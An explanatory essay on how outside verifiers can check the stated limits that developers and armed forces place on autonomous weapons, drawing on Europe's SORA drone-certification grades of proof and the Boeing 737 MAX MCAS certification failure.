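# How outsiders can verify a developer's stated limits on an autonomous system's use of force

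## What has to be checked, and what an outsider can see

Armed forces publish limits on what their autonomous weapons may do, and so do companies whose robots or software could end up in such weapons. A typical limit is that the system will not attack without a human decision. A stated limit is a statement, published or written into a contract, that a system will not do something or will do it only under named conditions. The people who write these limits are usually also the only ones who can see whether they hold. An outside verifier, meaning a person or body that neither built nor operates the system, has to rely on what the developer or armed force chooses to show and anything revealed by accident.

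There is no treaty on autonomous weapons that would give such a verifier the right to inspect. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that in November 2026 the states gave their group of experts two more years and left open whether the result will be binding. The outlet also reported that public information doesn't always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks.

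The problem predates the current weapons debate and isn't limited to weapons. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that outsiders are often "ill-equipped" to judge whether an AI developer acts on its stated principles. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. The sentence about the human decision isn't yet a verifiable claim, because it combines several claims that each need different evidence.

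### Four questions in one sentence

- Is the wording clear enough that someone could break it?
- Is the limit built into the system, or does it depend on people following instructions?
- Is the version in the field the one that the documents describe?
- Did actual use respect the limit?

Every weapon satisfies a loose reading of the example, because somebody decided to switch it on. A soldier who launches a drone that then hunts on its own for an hour has made a human decision. If the developer means a decision about each target, it has to say so in the text and specify what counts as deciding. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) made this criticism of the US policy of the time, which required a human operator to "select" the target. The policy's definition of selection didn't settle whether the operator had to move a cursor over the target's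 image, or could just say "Go" if only one group of targets was in play. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the operator to select the target with an unmistakable physical action and start the attack with a second one.

A developer can back a well-worded limit with an interlock, which is fire-control software that blocks the launch until the operator confirms, or with a line in the training manual that tells the operator to confirm. The published sentence would be the same in both cases.

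Verifiers also have to check which software version a finding covers, because weapon software changes. A finding about the version on the test range in March may not hold for the version at the front in June. Engineers deal with this through configuration control, which means recording every change so that the documents keep describing the system in use. Without those records, a verifier can reach a correct result about a version that is no longer in use.

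Verifying that a limit is built into the system does not show that operators respect it in use. An operator can approve forty targets in a row without looking at any of them, even though the interlock works perfectly each time. Nor does careful use show that the limit is built in, since a crew with no interlock may still confirm every target with great care.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and human-supervised weapons

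The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most of the debate uses a similar definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard" view and count the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch among those who share it. They point out that this broad definition covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines.

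A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and track potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the missile in. The operator may select an individual target or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole category, such as any tank of a given model.

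A human-supervised weapon (the Pentagon's term is "operator-supervised") is by definition fully autonomous. It selects and attacks targets by itself if the operator does nothing, but its designers have given the operator a way to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A missile-defence battery with one radar, one launcher and one console could have two settings. In the semi-autonomous setting, the console displays an incoming missile and waits for an officer to press a button. In the human-supervised setting, the battery fires unless the officer presses a different button. An outsider couldn't tell from a photograph which setting is on. The Pentagon's policy provides for weapons with both modes, and its definition of "semi-autonomous" depends on what a weapon "is intended" to do, which an outsider can't observe either. Gubrud and Altmann concluded more generally that where a semi-autonomous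 weapon already finds, tracks and prioritises targets, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a "(software) switch".

They did see one advantage for the verifier in testing, because a military that wants potent autonomous weapons will probably have to test them at length in autonomous mode, and large test programmes are hard to hide. That seems right for swarms built to attack major weapon systems, but it is less reassuring for a small drone that can be tested on a farm.

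The definition of a term can also determine how much a stated limit rules out. Lundgren and Wood describe a 2017 British military doctrine that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, the United Kingdom could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, while ruling out almost nothing that anyone could build. A later doctrine softened the definition. Sometimes a change of wording looks worse than it is. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped "human" before "operator" in its new definition of an autonomous weapon, but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change.

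The new glossary did less to clarify "selection", the word that had bothered Gubrud and Altmann. Target selection used to mean the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and now means its "identification" for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets by itself, so only the words "for engagement" distinguish the human's role from the weapon's. Outsiders still have no description of what the operator must physically do.

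### Four forms of stated limit, and who can withdraw them

The weakest form is the public pledge. On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers signed a letter against arming general-purpose robots, as Ventresca reported in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech* (2022). ANYbotics, one of the signatories, keeps the full text on its website as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. The companies promised not to weaponize their robots or software, not to support others who do, and to review customers' intended applications "when possible". They also said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves.

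One of the six was Unitree, a Chinese maker of cheap four-legged robots, and its case is a fair test of how much an outsider can learn from public material. In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing showed two armed Unitree robots in a military training exercise, one with a rifle and one with a rocket launcher, according to Kharon, a firm that investigates companies' links to sanctioned and military bodies. In August, Unitree responded to the general charge, saying that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications (quoted in Sun, 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*).

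Public evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that Unitree robots have been armed, but not whether Unitree broke its pledge. Kharon could not establish how the Chinese military got its robots. However, it found procurement records from December 2022, two months after the letter, in which North University of China gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of a Unitree purchase. That is awkward for Unitree, which had just promised to review its customers' intentions when possible, but nobody outside the company knows whether it tried. Sun thinks the company "isn't really lying", because China's system of subsidies and university purchasing brings civilian products to the military without the maker's consent. The footage also needs careful interpretation, because Sun and Kharon differ on what appears to be the same 2024 broadcast of a Chinese–Cambodian exercise. Sun writes that the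 robots carried assault rifles, while Kharon describes them working alongside armed quadcopters.

Any signatory can withdraw from a pledge like this, either publicly or by quietly ceasing to follow it. The letter created no body to hear complaints.

A company principle is a standing rule that a firm sets for itself. In 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon project on using AI to identify targets, Google published a list of applications that it would not pursue. Google's *AI Principles* listed weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them. It is debatable whether that wording covers a general-purpose image model that one customer in a thousand uses for targeting. The page also carried a warning that the list "may evolve". On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge. According to Fortune's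 *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a spokesperson who was asked about the change pointed to a blog post that didn't mention the old pledge. A company can withdraw a principle overnight without anyone else's agreement, but outsiders can see that it has done so if someone kept the old text.

A contract clause, such as the terms on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, binds more firmly because ordinarily neither party can change it without the other's consent. The parties can still agree to amend the clause or let the contract end. If the customer breaks the clause and the supplier doesn't know or doesn't object, a third party usually has no standing to enforce it and may never have seen the full text.

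The remaining form is a restriction built into the system. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists measures that designers can apply to a weapon's "parameters of use": the type of target, the length of time it operates, the area it covers, and some means of deactivation or fail-safe. For example, a munition could be built to attack only radar transmitters inside a box drawn on a map, and to disarm itself after thirty minutes. The paper also lists controls on the surroundings (keeping civilians out of the area) and on the interaction between human and machine (letting the user supervise and intervene). Designers can provide for these controls, but they can't build in the human conduct the controls depend on.

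A limit built into software is harder to ignore than a pledge, but its removal is much harder to notice. The developer, the armed force, or a technician with the right credentials may be able to change the software and remove the limit without announcing it. Armed forces have good reasons to want software they can change quickly. The Pentagon requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed", which helps to correct faults but would equally help to lift a restriction.

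### Five levels of access

The claims a verifier can settle depend on their access. Beyond public documents, access is normally restricted, meaning that the developer or operator decides what the verifier sees, for how long, and what the verifier may publish. The levels of access below run roughly from least to most intrusive, but the order isn't strict. For example, an investigator may have the records of one attack without having seen any of the code.

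| What the verifier sees | Clear wording? | Built in? | Same version in the field? | Respected in use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public documents | Yes, if the definitions are public too | Only the developer's word | No | Rarely, though footage can expose a breach |
| Internal documents | Yes, including exceptions and lower orders | What the designers specified | What the change records list | What the operators' orders were |
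| Supervised testing | Partly: vague terms come to light | Whether the limit held under test conditions | Only for the unit under test | No |
| Inspection of the system and its code | Partly: the code fixes one reading | The best evidence, short of proof | Yes, for units the verifier can compare | No |
| Records of real use | Partly: how operators read the terms | Whether it held on those occasions | Sometimes, if the record includes the version | Yes, if the records are complete and genuine |

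In testing, one attack without a confirmation shows that the limit fails, but a run of successes only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a weapon fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, so 300 clean trials are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1%. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble combat and that the weapon was in the mode its crews will use. If an operator can switch modes, trials in the approved mode provide no evidence about the other one, however many are run.

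A verifier who reads the code can find the interlock and see which conditions open it, but can't easily show that no other route to firing exists. Another route might be in a configuration file, in data loaded before a mission or in a later update. Gubrud and Altmann judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and thought that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. By contrast, they thought inspectors could check a total ban on uncrewed armed vehicles fairly easily, because most such vehicles have no room for a crew. The access a verifier needs therefore depends heavily on the stated limit.

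An engagement record is the stored data of one use of a weapon: what the operator saw, what the operator commanded and when the weapon fired. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar records, called audit trails, for AI in safety-critical applications, along with third-party audits and exercises in which a team tries to make a system misbehave. A genuine and complete engagement record comes closest to showing whether a human decided on a particular attack. However, it can't show what the weapon would have done if the human had refused, and the party under suspicion normally holds the record.

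### Three ways to rank written rules

A stated limit usually belongs to a tiered written procedure, a set of rules ranked to show which rule prevails and how firmly it binds. Writers rank these rules in three quite different ways, and it's easy to mistake a high position in one ranking for a high position in another.

One way to rank the documents that set limits is by authority. Treaties and statutes rank highest, followed by a ministry's directives, each service's regulations, and a unit's own orders. Rules of engagement, which set when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, apply the higher rules to a particular operation. A lower document can normally narrow what a higher one permits, but can't widen it. The higher documents tend to be public but general, while the details that decide an actual case are in the lower ones, much of which is secret and so hard for a verifier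 to check. A limit that appears only in a press release may have no place in this ranking.

Stated limits can also be ranked by the strength of their wording. In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Aircraft manuals use labels in a similar way. By common convention, a "warning" concerns injury or death, a "caution" concerns damage to equipment, and a "note" adds useful information. The Pentagon's directive uses wording of several strengths. Certain weapons "must" have senior approval, whereas the paperwork explaining why a weapon is exempt "should" exist before development begins. Designs "will" allow appropriate levels of human judgment, which is hard to rank because "will" can express an order or a prediction. The "will not" in a company's pledge has the same ambiguity.

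The last ranking is by grade of proof, or how the applicant must support the claim that a rule holds. At the bottom, the applicant only has to declare that it does. Higher up, the applicant must supply evidence such as test results, and at the top a third party checks that evidence. Europe's civil drone rules define such grades explicitly. The Pentagon has a looser version, which ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

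These rankings vary independently. A minister could sign a directive that a weapon "shall not" attack without a human decision, and the only evidence that the weapon complies could be a letter from its manufacturer. That rule would have high authority, the strongest wording and the lowest grade of proof.

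## Civil drone rules that grade the proof behind a claim

Under Europe's civil drone rules, a letter from the manufacturer can count as proof up to a certain level of risk. Above that level, a public authority has to check the claim. Operators and regulators determine the level with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of drone regulators called the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS). SORA covers flights that are too risky for the rules on hobby drones but less risky than the most dangerous operations, such as carrying passengers.

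The current version, 2.5, is JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). European operators use an adaptation by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which makes up most of EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The aim is for drones to endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does. EASA translates this into fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The method doesn't cover the added danger from weapons or munitions on board, so it can serve only as a model for checking limits on force.

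### From a flight plan to an assurance level

The operator describes the drone, the place, the height and the procedures, then works out a ground risk class from 1 to 10. The class depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the highest population density in the flight area and a margin around it. A drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second gets class 4 over small farms, with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and class 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000.

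The operator can subtract points for measures that protect people on the ground. Each point represents roughly a tenfold cut in risk. The number of points depends on how good the measure is and how well the operator proves it. A device that softens the impact, such as a parachute, earns two points if its quality and the proof are both rated high, one if both are at least medium, and none otherwise. If the final class is still above 7, the flight is outside SORA's scope.

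The air risk class, from a to d, describes how often the drone would meet a crewed aircraft. Class a is airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use, such as a reserved zone, and class d has the highest risk of an encounter. Operators can lower the class by restricting where and when they fly. During the flight, they manage the remaining risk by watching the sky or using equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft.

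The two classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. A higher level means the authority needs more confidence that the operator will keep control of the drone. In class b airspace, a flight by the 2.5-metre drone is SAIL III over the farms and SAIL V over the suburb. In class d airspace, every flight is SAIL VI.

The level then determines what the operator has to show for each of 17 safety objectives, which include crew training, maintenance and recovery from human error. At each level, an objective is graded low, medium or high, unless EASA exempts the operator from showing anything for it. The table shows how many objectives have each grade and who has to vouch for the drone's design.

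| SAIL | Exempt | Low | Medium | High | Proof of the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Authority may accept the designer's statement |
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Authority may accept the designer's statement |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Authority may accept the designer's statement |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 | EASA design verification report |
| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | EASA type certificate |
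| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | EASA type certificate |

One objective requires the operator to check that the drone is in the configuration that the designer set out in the flight manual, though at SAIL I and II the authority can take the operator's word for this too. Weapons verifiers also have to determine whether the version in the field matches the documents.

### The three grades of proof

Every grade combines two things. Integrity is how much a measure reduces the risk, and assurance is how certain one can be that it really does so. EASA calls the combination robustness and sets it equal to the lower of the two:

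$$\text{robustness} = \min(\text{integrity}, \text{assurance})$$

An excellent measure with weak proof therefore counts as a weak measure. Strong proof doesn't rescue a poor measure either.

EASA words the three grades of assurance as follows:

- **Low:** "the applicant declares that the required level of integrity has been achieved".
- **Medium:** the applicant makes the same declaration and names the supporting documents, which "should be provided to the competent authority".
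- **High:** the level of integrity is "verified to be acceptable by the competent authority" or by an entity that the authority designates.

In its briefing slides, EASA calls whoever assesses the evidence the "competent third party" and says this may be the authority itself or a body the authority chooses.

The medium grade has a large exception for applicants who follow a method of compliance that EASA has published. They may not have to submit the evidence with the application. The authority then receives a declaration and a reference to documents it hasn't seen, which is closer to the low grade than the name "medium" suggests.

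Even at the low grade, the applicant must meet the requirement and have the necessary evidence. The applicant can keep this evidence in its own files, but the authority can ask for it at any time. For flights up to SAIL II in which the pilot keeps the drone in sight, the authority may check only a compliance matrix, which lists each requirement beside the document and page that deal with it. The authority can then issue the permit without receiving the operations manual.

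### What changed from version 2.0

The previous version was JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2019). Version 2.5 splits the process into two phases, so that operator and authority can agree on the requirements before the operator collects the proof. It also removes some of the safety objectives and replaces two grades of containment, "basic" and "enhanced", with low, medium and high. (Containment means keeping the drone inside its approved area.)

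EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) acknowledges that the old version was stricter in some cases, particularly on containment. EASA reworded the grades of proof for Europe, mainly to make clear that an applicant who makes a declaration must still meet the requirement. It removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements, which it considered not proportionate enough, but still recommends that operators assess their vulnerability to cyberattack, particularly above SAIL III.

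The two versions overlap in practice. Civil Aviation Authority Norway gave operators until 31 March 2026 to apply under version 2.0 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Its permits last two years, so some Norwegian operators may be flying under the old rules until 2028. A reader who sees that a drone has "SORA approval" therefore has to check which version the authority applied.

### An operator claims that its drone cannot leave a stated area

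Under SORA, a drone normally flies in an inner space surrounded by a margin, where the crew must bring a straying drone back or land it. The inner space and margin together form the operational volume. A drone that leaves this volume must end its flight at once and should come down inside a buffer on the ground, which is normally at least as wide as the volume is high. For a volume with a ceiling of 120 metres, the buffer would normally be at least 120 metres wide.

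EASA works through an example with a 2.5-metre drone that flies at up to 30 metres per second in a SAIL III operation. The operator first asks how far the drone could get if it flew away at full speed for three minutes:

$$30 \text{ m/s} \times 180 \text{ s} = 5{,}400 \text{ m}$$

The operator then estimates the average population density within that distance, because nobody can predict the direction of a fly-away. In the example, the average is between 1,000 and 4,000 people per square kilometre and there are no large outdoor crowds within 1 kilometre, so low containment is enough. The operator has to write into its documents the conditions that no crowd within 1 kilometre exceeds 40,000 people and that the average density is no more than 50,000 people per square kilometre.

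If 60,000 people were coming to an open-air concert 800 metres away, EASA's table would require medium containment, or high containment if the operation were only SAIL I or II. At a low SAIL, the operator has had to prove less about keeping control of the drone, so the containment has to make up for that when a large crowd is nearby. The same drone and the same claim can therefore need any of the three grades of proof.

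**At the low grade**, the applicant must declare either that no single failure expected during a component's life will take the drone out of the operational volume, or that the probability of leaving is below 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. To support the declaration, the designer must test the technical means of ending the flight and appraise the design, for which a simple written justification with diagrams is enough. The operator must test the emergency procedures. The authority learns who has vouched for the claim and which papers it could request, but unless it requests them, it has no evidence of its own that the drone will stay in the operational volume.

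**At the medium grade**, the figure is still 1 in 1,000, but in addition no single failure of any kind may take the drone beyond the ground buffer. If a software error could do so directly, the developer must have followed a recognised standard. One solution is an independent system that cuts the flight short. The applicant needs evidence from testing, analysis, simulation, inspection and design review, and must prove the emergency procedures with flight tests or a validated simulation. If the authority receives this material, it can see what the applicant tested and judge whether the results support the claim, but it still depends on the applicant's choice of tests and honest reporting. If the designer has instead declared compliance with EASA's published method, the authority may know only which method the designer claims to have used.

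At the high grade, the probability of the drone leaving the volume must be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. EASA verifies the design and issues a report, and the national authority or its designated entity validates the rest, such as the procedures, so the authority can rely on the judgment of someone who neither built the drone nor flies it.

The claim that a drone "cannot leave" has become a claim that it leaves less than once in 1,000 hours, or less than once in 10,000 hours. A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year could have several escapes a year at the low or medium grade and still comply with the rule. This allowance is reasonable because machines fail, and the authority can test a numerical limit but not a claim that escape is impossible.

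However, testing alone soon becomes impractical. By the calculation in the previous section, 3,000 hours without an escape would support the figure of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous flight. EASA uses the same arithmetic when it lets designers use flight tests to prove general reliability. It asks for at least 30 failure-free hours at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III, and doesn't consider the approach feasible from SAIL IV upwards. The tests have to include the limits of the drone's flight envelope, and the designer has to confirm that the results are still valid after any change of configuration.

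### How declarations hold up in practice

There is little public evidence on how often a declaration turns out to be wrong. EASA's note on version 2.5, written after nearly four years of experience with SORA in Europe, gives no figures. It does report that operators and national authorities had found ambiguities in the old text. The new emphasis on the applicant's duty to meet the requirement suggests that some applicants had thought the declaration was enough, though EASA doesn't say so.

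EASA plans to monitor the new version using permit counts, feedback from authorities and operators, and data on usage and incidents. Incident data will probably miss many false declarations. Suppose a drone escapes on average once in 100 hours, ten times the limit at the low grade, and flies 50 hours a year. The expected number of escapes is 0.5, so the chance of a year without any is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. An escape may also do no harm and go unnoticed if the drone comes down in a field. A better measure would be the share of audited declarations for which the operator couldn't produce adequate evidence. Authorities have the power to collect that information, but EASA doesn't list it among the data it plans to use.

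The main argument for accepting declarations is therefore that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. A wrong declaration about a small drone over farmland will rarely kill anyone, and checking every file would leave authorities less time for dangerous flights. This argument doesn't apply to weapons, because one wrong declaration may kill many people.

### Applying the grades to limits on force

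A spatial boundary suits this treatment because anyone with a reliable position record can tell whether the drone crossed it. Some limits on weapons suit it too. Boulanin and colleagues' list of design measures includes limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and a verifier could set a maximum failure rate for either. A verifier could do the same for a rule that the weapon won't fire until an operator presses a button.

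"Only military targets" is a much harder limit to verify. Suppose a developer declared that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks would hit a civilian object. To test this, a verifier has to know what each object was. The organisers of a range test know because they placed the targets. In combat, a pickup truck carrying ammunition may look identical to one carrying a family, and the only account of which was which may come from the side that fired. The rate a verifier should test against is also unclear. SORA's safety targets are based on the level of risk that society already accepts from crewed aviation, but it's hard to imagine a state publishing the rate of attacks on civilians that it would accept.

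SORA also depends on reliable knowledge of the harm drones cause. EASA considers the risk that fatal accidents go unreported "almost non-existent". That's reasonable for a drone crash in a European suburb, but in a war, people often dispute how many died and whether the dead were civilians or combatants.

Deliberate interference is a further difficulty. SORA's containment figures mostly concern technical failures, and EASA leaves security outside the method's scope. An enemy may jam a weapon's navigation or deceive its sensors, and its owner may decide to lift the limit. A failure rate from peacetime testing provides very little information about either.

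The biggest difference, though, is the permit. A civil operator that needs one can't legally fly without it, so if the proof is inadequate, the authority can ask for more evidence, demand changes or refuse the permit. Most outsiders who check a weapon have no such approval to withhold, so the weapon stays in service even if the proof is inadequate. Even SORA's lowest grade lets an authority demand the evidence behind a declaration. Nobody had that power over the six robot makers that promised in 2022 not to weaponize their products, so their pledge would fall below the lowest grade.

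## The Boeing 737 MAX: a limit that changed after it was written down

Unlike most outsiders who check weapons, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can block a new airliner from carrying passengers until it has certified the model. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had made this software much more powerful during flight testing, but its safety assessment still described the earlier version. The software contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. The MAX was then grounded worldwide for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported.

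Two inquiries traced the paperwork. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports what a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found in two weeks of going through Boeing's certification documents. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements are harsher than the Technical Review's.

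### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with the older models.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. Pilots use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS used it to change how heavy the column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a new use of a control surface that the regulations had never accounted for.

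MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one of them. If that reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down in an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could trim the nose back up, but MCAS could then activate again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, and MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian one. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

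### The chain of documents, from regulation to checklist

An airliner's safety case runs through a chain of documents, in which each one is supposed to apply the one above it.

| Document | Who writes and approves it | MCAS in this document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | The FAA writes it, and it binds the manufacturer | No rule foresaw this use of the stabiliser |
| Accepted means of compliance | The FAA publishes advisory circulars that describe ways to comply | Guidance on how quickly pilots react to a fault |
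| System safety assessment | Boeing writes it; the FAA, or Boeing staff acting for it, approve it | An early version of the software |
| Flight manual | Boeing writes it; the FAA approves it | Only some of the operating procedures |
| Crew operating manual and checklists | Boeing writes them; the FAA doesn't have to approve them | A description in the draft, which Boeing later removed |

The regulations require the flight manual to contain all normal and emergency procedures. In practice, the FAA's own guidance on the rule loosened it by letting Boeing put most of these procedures in the crew operating manual and checklists, which Boeing could change without the FAA's approval.

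When an engineer changes a value in the software, configuration control requires someone to find every document that relies on the old value and either update it or record why it can stay as it is. This is harder for an aircraft like the MAX, which Boeing certified as a variant of a 1967 design, because the manufacturer of a variant reassesses only what it has changed and whatever the change affects. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but the sensors were neither new nor affected by MCAS, so the rules didn't require anyone to reassess them.

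### How the severity of a failure sets the proof

Europe's civil drone rules base the required strength of proof on the risk of the whole flight. For airliners, the manufacturer classifies each possible failure by its consequences, and worse failures require stronger proof that they will be rare. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as "minor", so its internal requirements allowed a probability of 1 in 1,000, and Boeing didn't have to support that figure with a numerical analysis. It classed another MCAS failure as "hazardous", with a limit of 1 in 10 million.

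Boeing didn't have to meet that limit with the equipment alone. It also took credit for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. A system failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have been rare enough:

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$$

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way wasn't standard practice.

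The choice of category mattered more than this calculation. The category above hazardous, "catastrophic", usually has a limit of about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Under long-standing FAA guidance, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic classification would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could set off MCAS.

What kept the failure out of the top category was the expected response of the pilots. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, often for one second to recognise it and three more to react. Boeing used those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move

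$$0.27 \times 4 = 1.08 \text{ degrees}$$

before the pilot stepped in, and Boeing expected the pilot to cope with that. The review team found no studies that supported the FAA's timings. It did find a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded about four seconds as the typical reaction time in its internal papers, but repeatedly mentioned the slower response there as well. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing never told the FAA or airlines about the result, and no rule required it to.

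### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated. During flight tests, the MAX handled unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds as well. It raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees because a control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. The Seattle Times published both figures in March 2019, a week after the second crash.

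After the increase, a limit that the software had enforced on its own depended on the pilot. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS took about 2.2 seconds to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, so it would have stopped by itself before the four seconds were up. Moving it by 2.5 degrees took about 9.3 seconds, so the pilot had to interrupt MCAS within those four seconds to keep the movement near 1 degree.

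The limit also applied to each activation, and nothing capped the total. Boeing concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would trim the aircraft fully after each. If the crew undid only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three activations, although MCAS had never exceeded its limit. A limit on a weapon can have the same gap if it caps the shots per authorisation but not the number of authorisations.

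(The Joint Authorities Technical Review also mentions a figure of 0.6 units, but it comes from a separate test of handling when the aircraft is out of trim. Boeing based that test on three seconds of ordinary electric trim at 0.2 degrees per second, and didn't use MCAS's faster rate.)

### Which papers changed, and who saw them

Boeing gave each version of the MCAS requirements a letter. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added the low-speed values, and the MAX entered service with Revision E. The system safety assessment stopped at Revision C. The review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after that version.

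Boeing left the assessment unrevised because it had decided that high speed was still the critical case. That was an engineering judgement, which makes the outdated document harder to dismiss as a clerical slip. The judgement may have looked sensible for the aerodynamics, but it didn't account for what a crew would face if a faulty sensor set off the stronger version soon after take-off.

The two senior managers of the MAX programme approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, at about 8 a.m. according to the House Transportation Committee. At 11:16 that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the crew operating manual and training material. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee couldn't determine whether the pilot knew about it.

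The FAA's engineers were in a similar position. Boeing didn't update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. The information the FAA did receive was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that, from these documents, FAA technical staff wouldn't have learned key details such as the signals MCAS used and its "limits of authority", meaning how far it could move the stabiliser. Some FAA staff may have learned more in briefings, but the review team had no access to what Boeing told them there. The preliminary assessment also reached the FAA too late to influence the design.

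The FAA board that decides what training pilots need wasn't fully aware of MCAS, and the board couldn't judge whether pilots should train for an MCAS failure because the description was gone from the manual. The pilots had no description of MCAS.

Part of this was deliberate. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. The committee accepts that this description was technically accurate, and that some of the documents Boeing gave the FAA described MCAS as new.

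Boeing disputes the committee's reading of the 2013 record and told it that the record shows the team deciding to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the team had also adopted the plan for outsiders. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the manual was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, not to "educate them on the system details". John Hamilton, another Boeing executive, told the committee in October 2019 that the company now understood that pilots wanted more information and would put it in the manuals.

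### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate part of its checking to qualified private people. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a unit of Boeing employees approved documents and decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design complied with the rules. They were supposed to put the FAA's interests first while they did this work.

The unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff assigned to each Boeing airliner programme. At the start of the MAX project, the FAA delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the work went on. It first kept responsibility for safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too.

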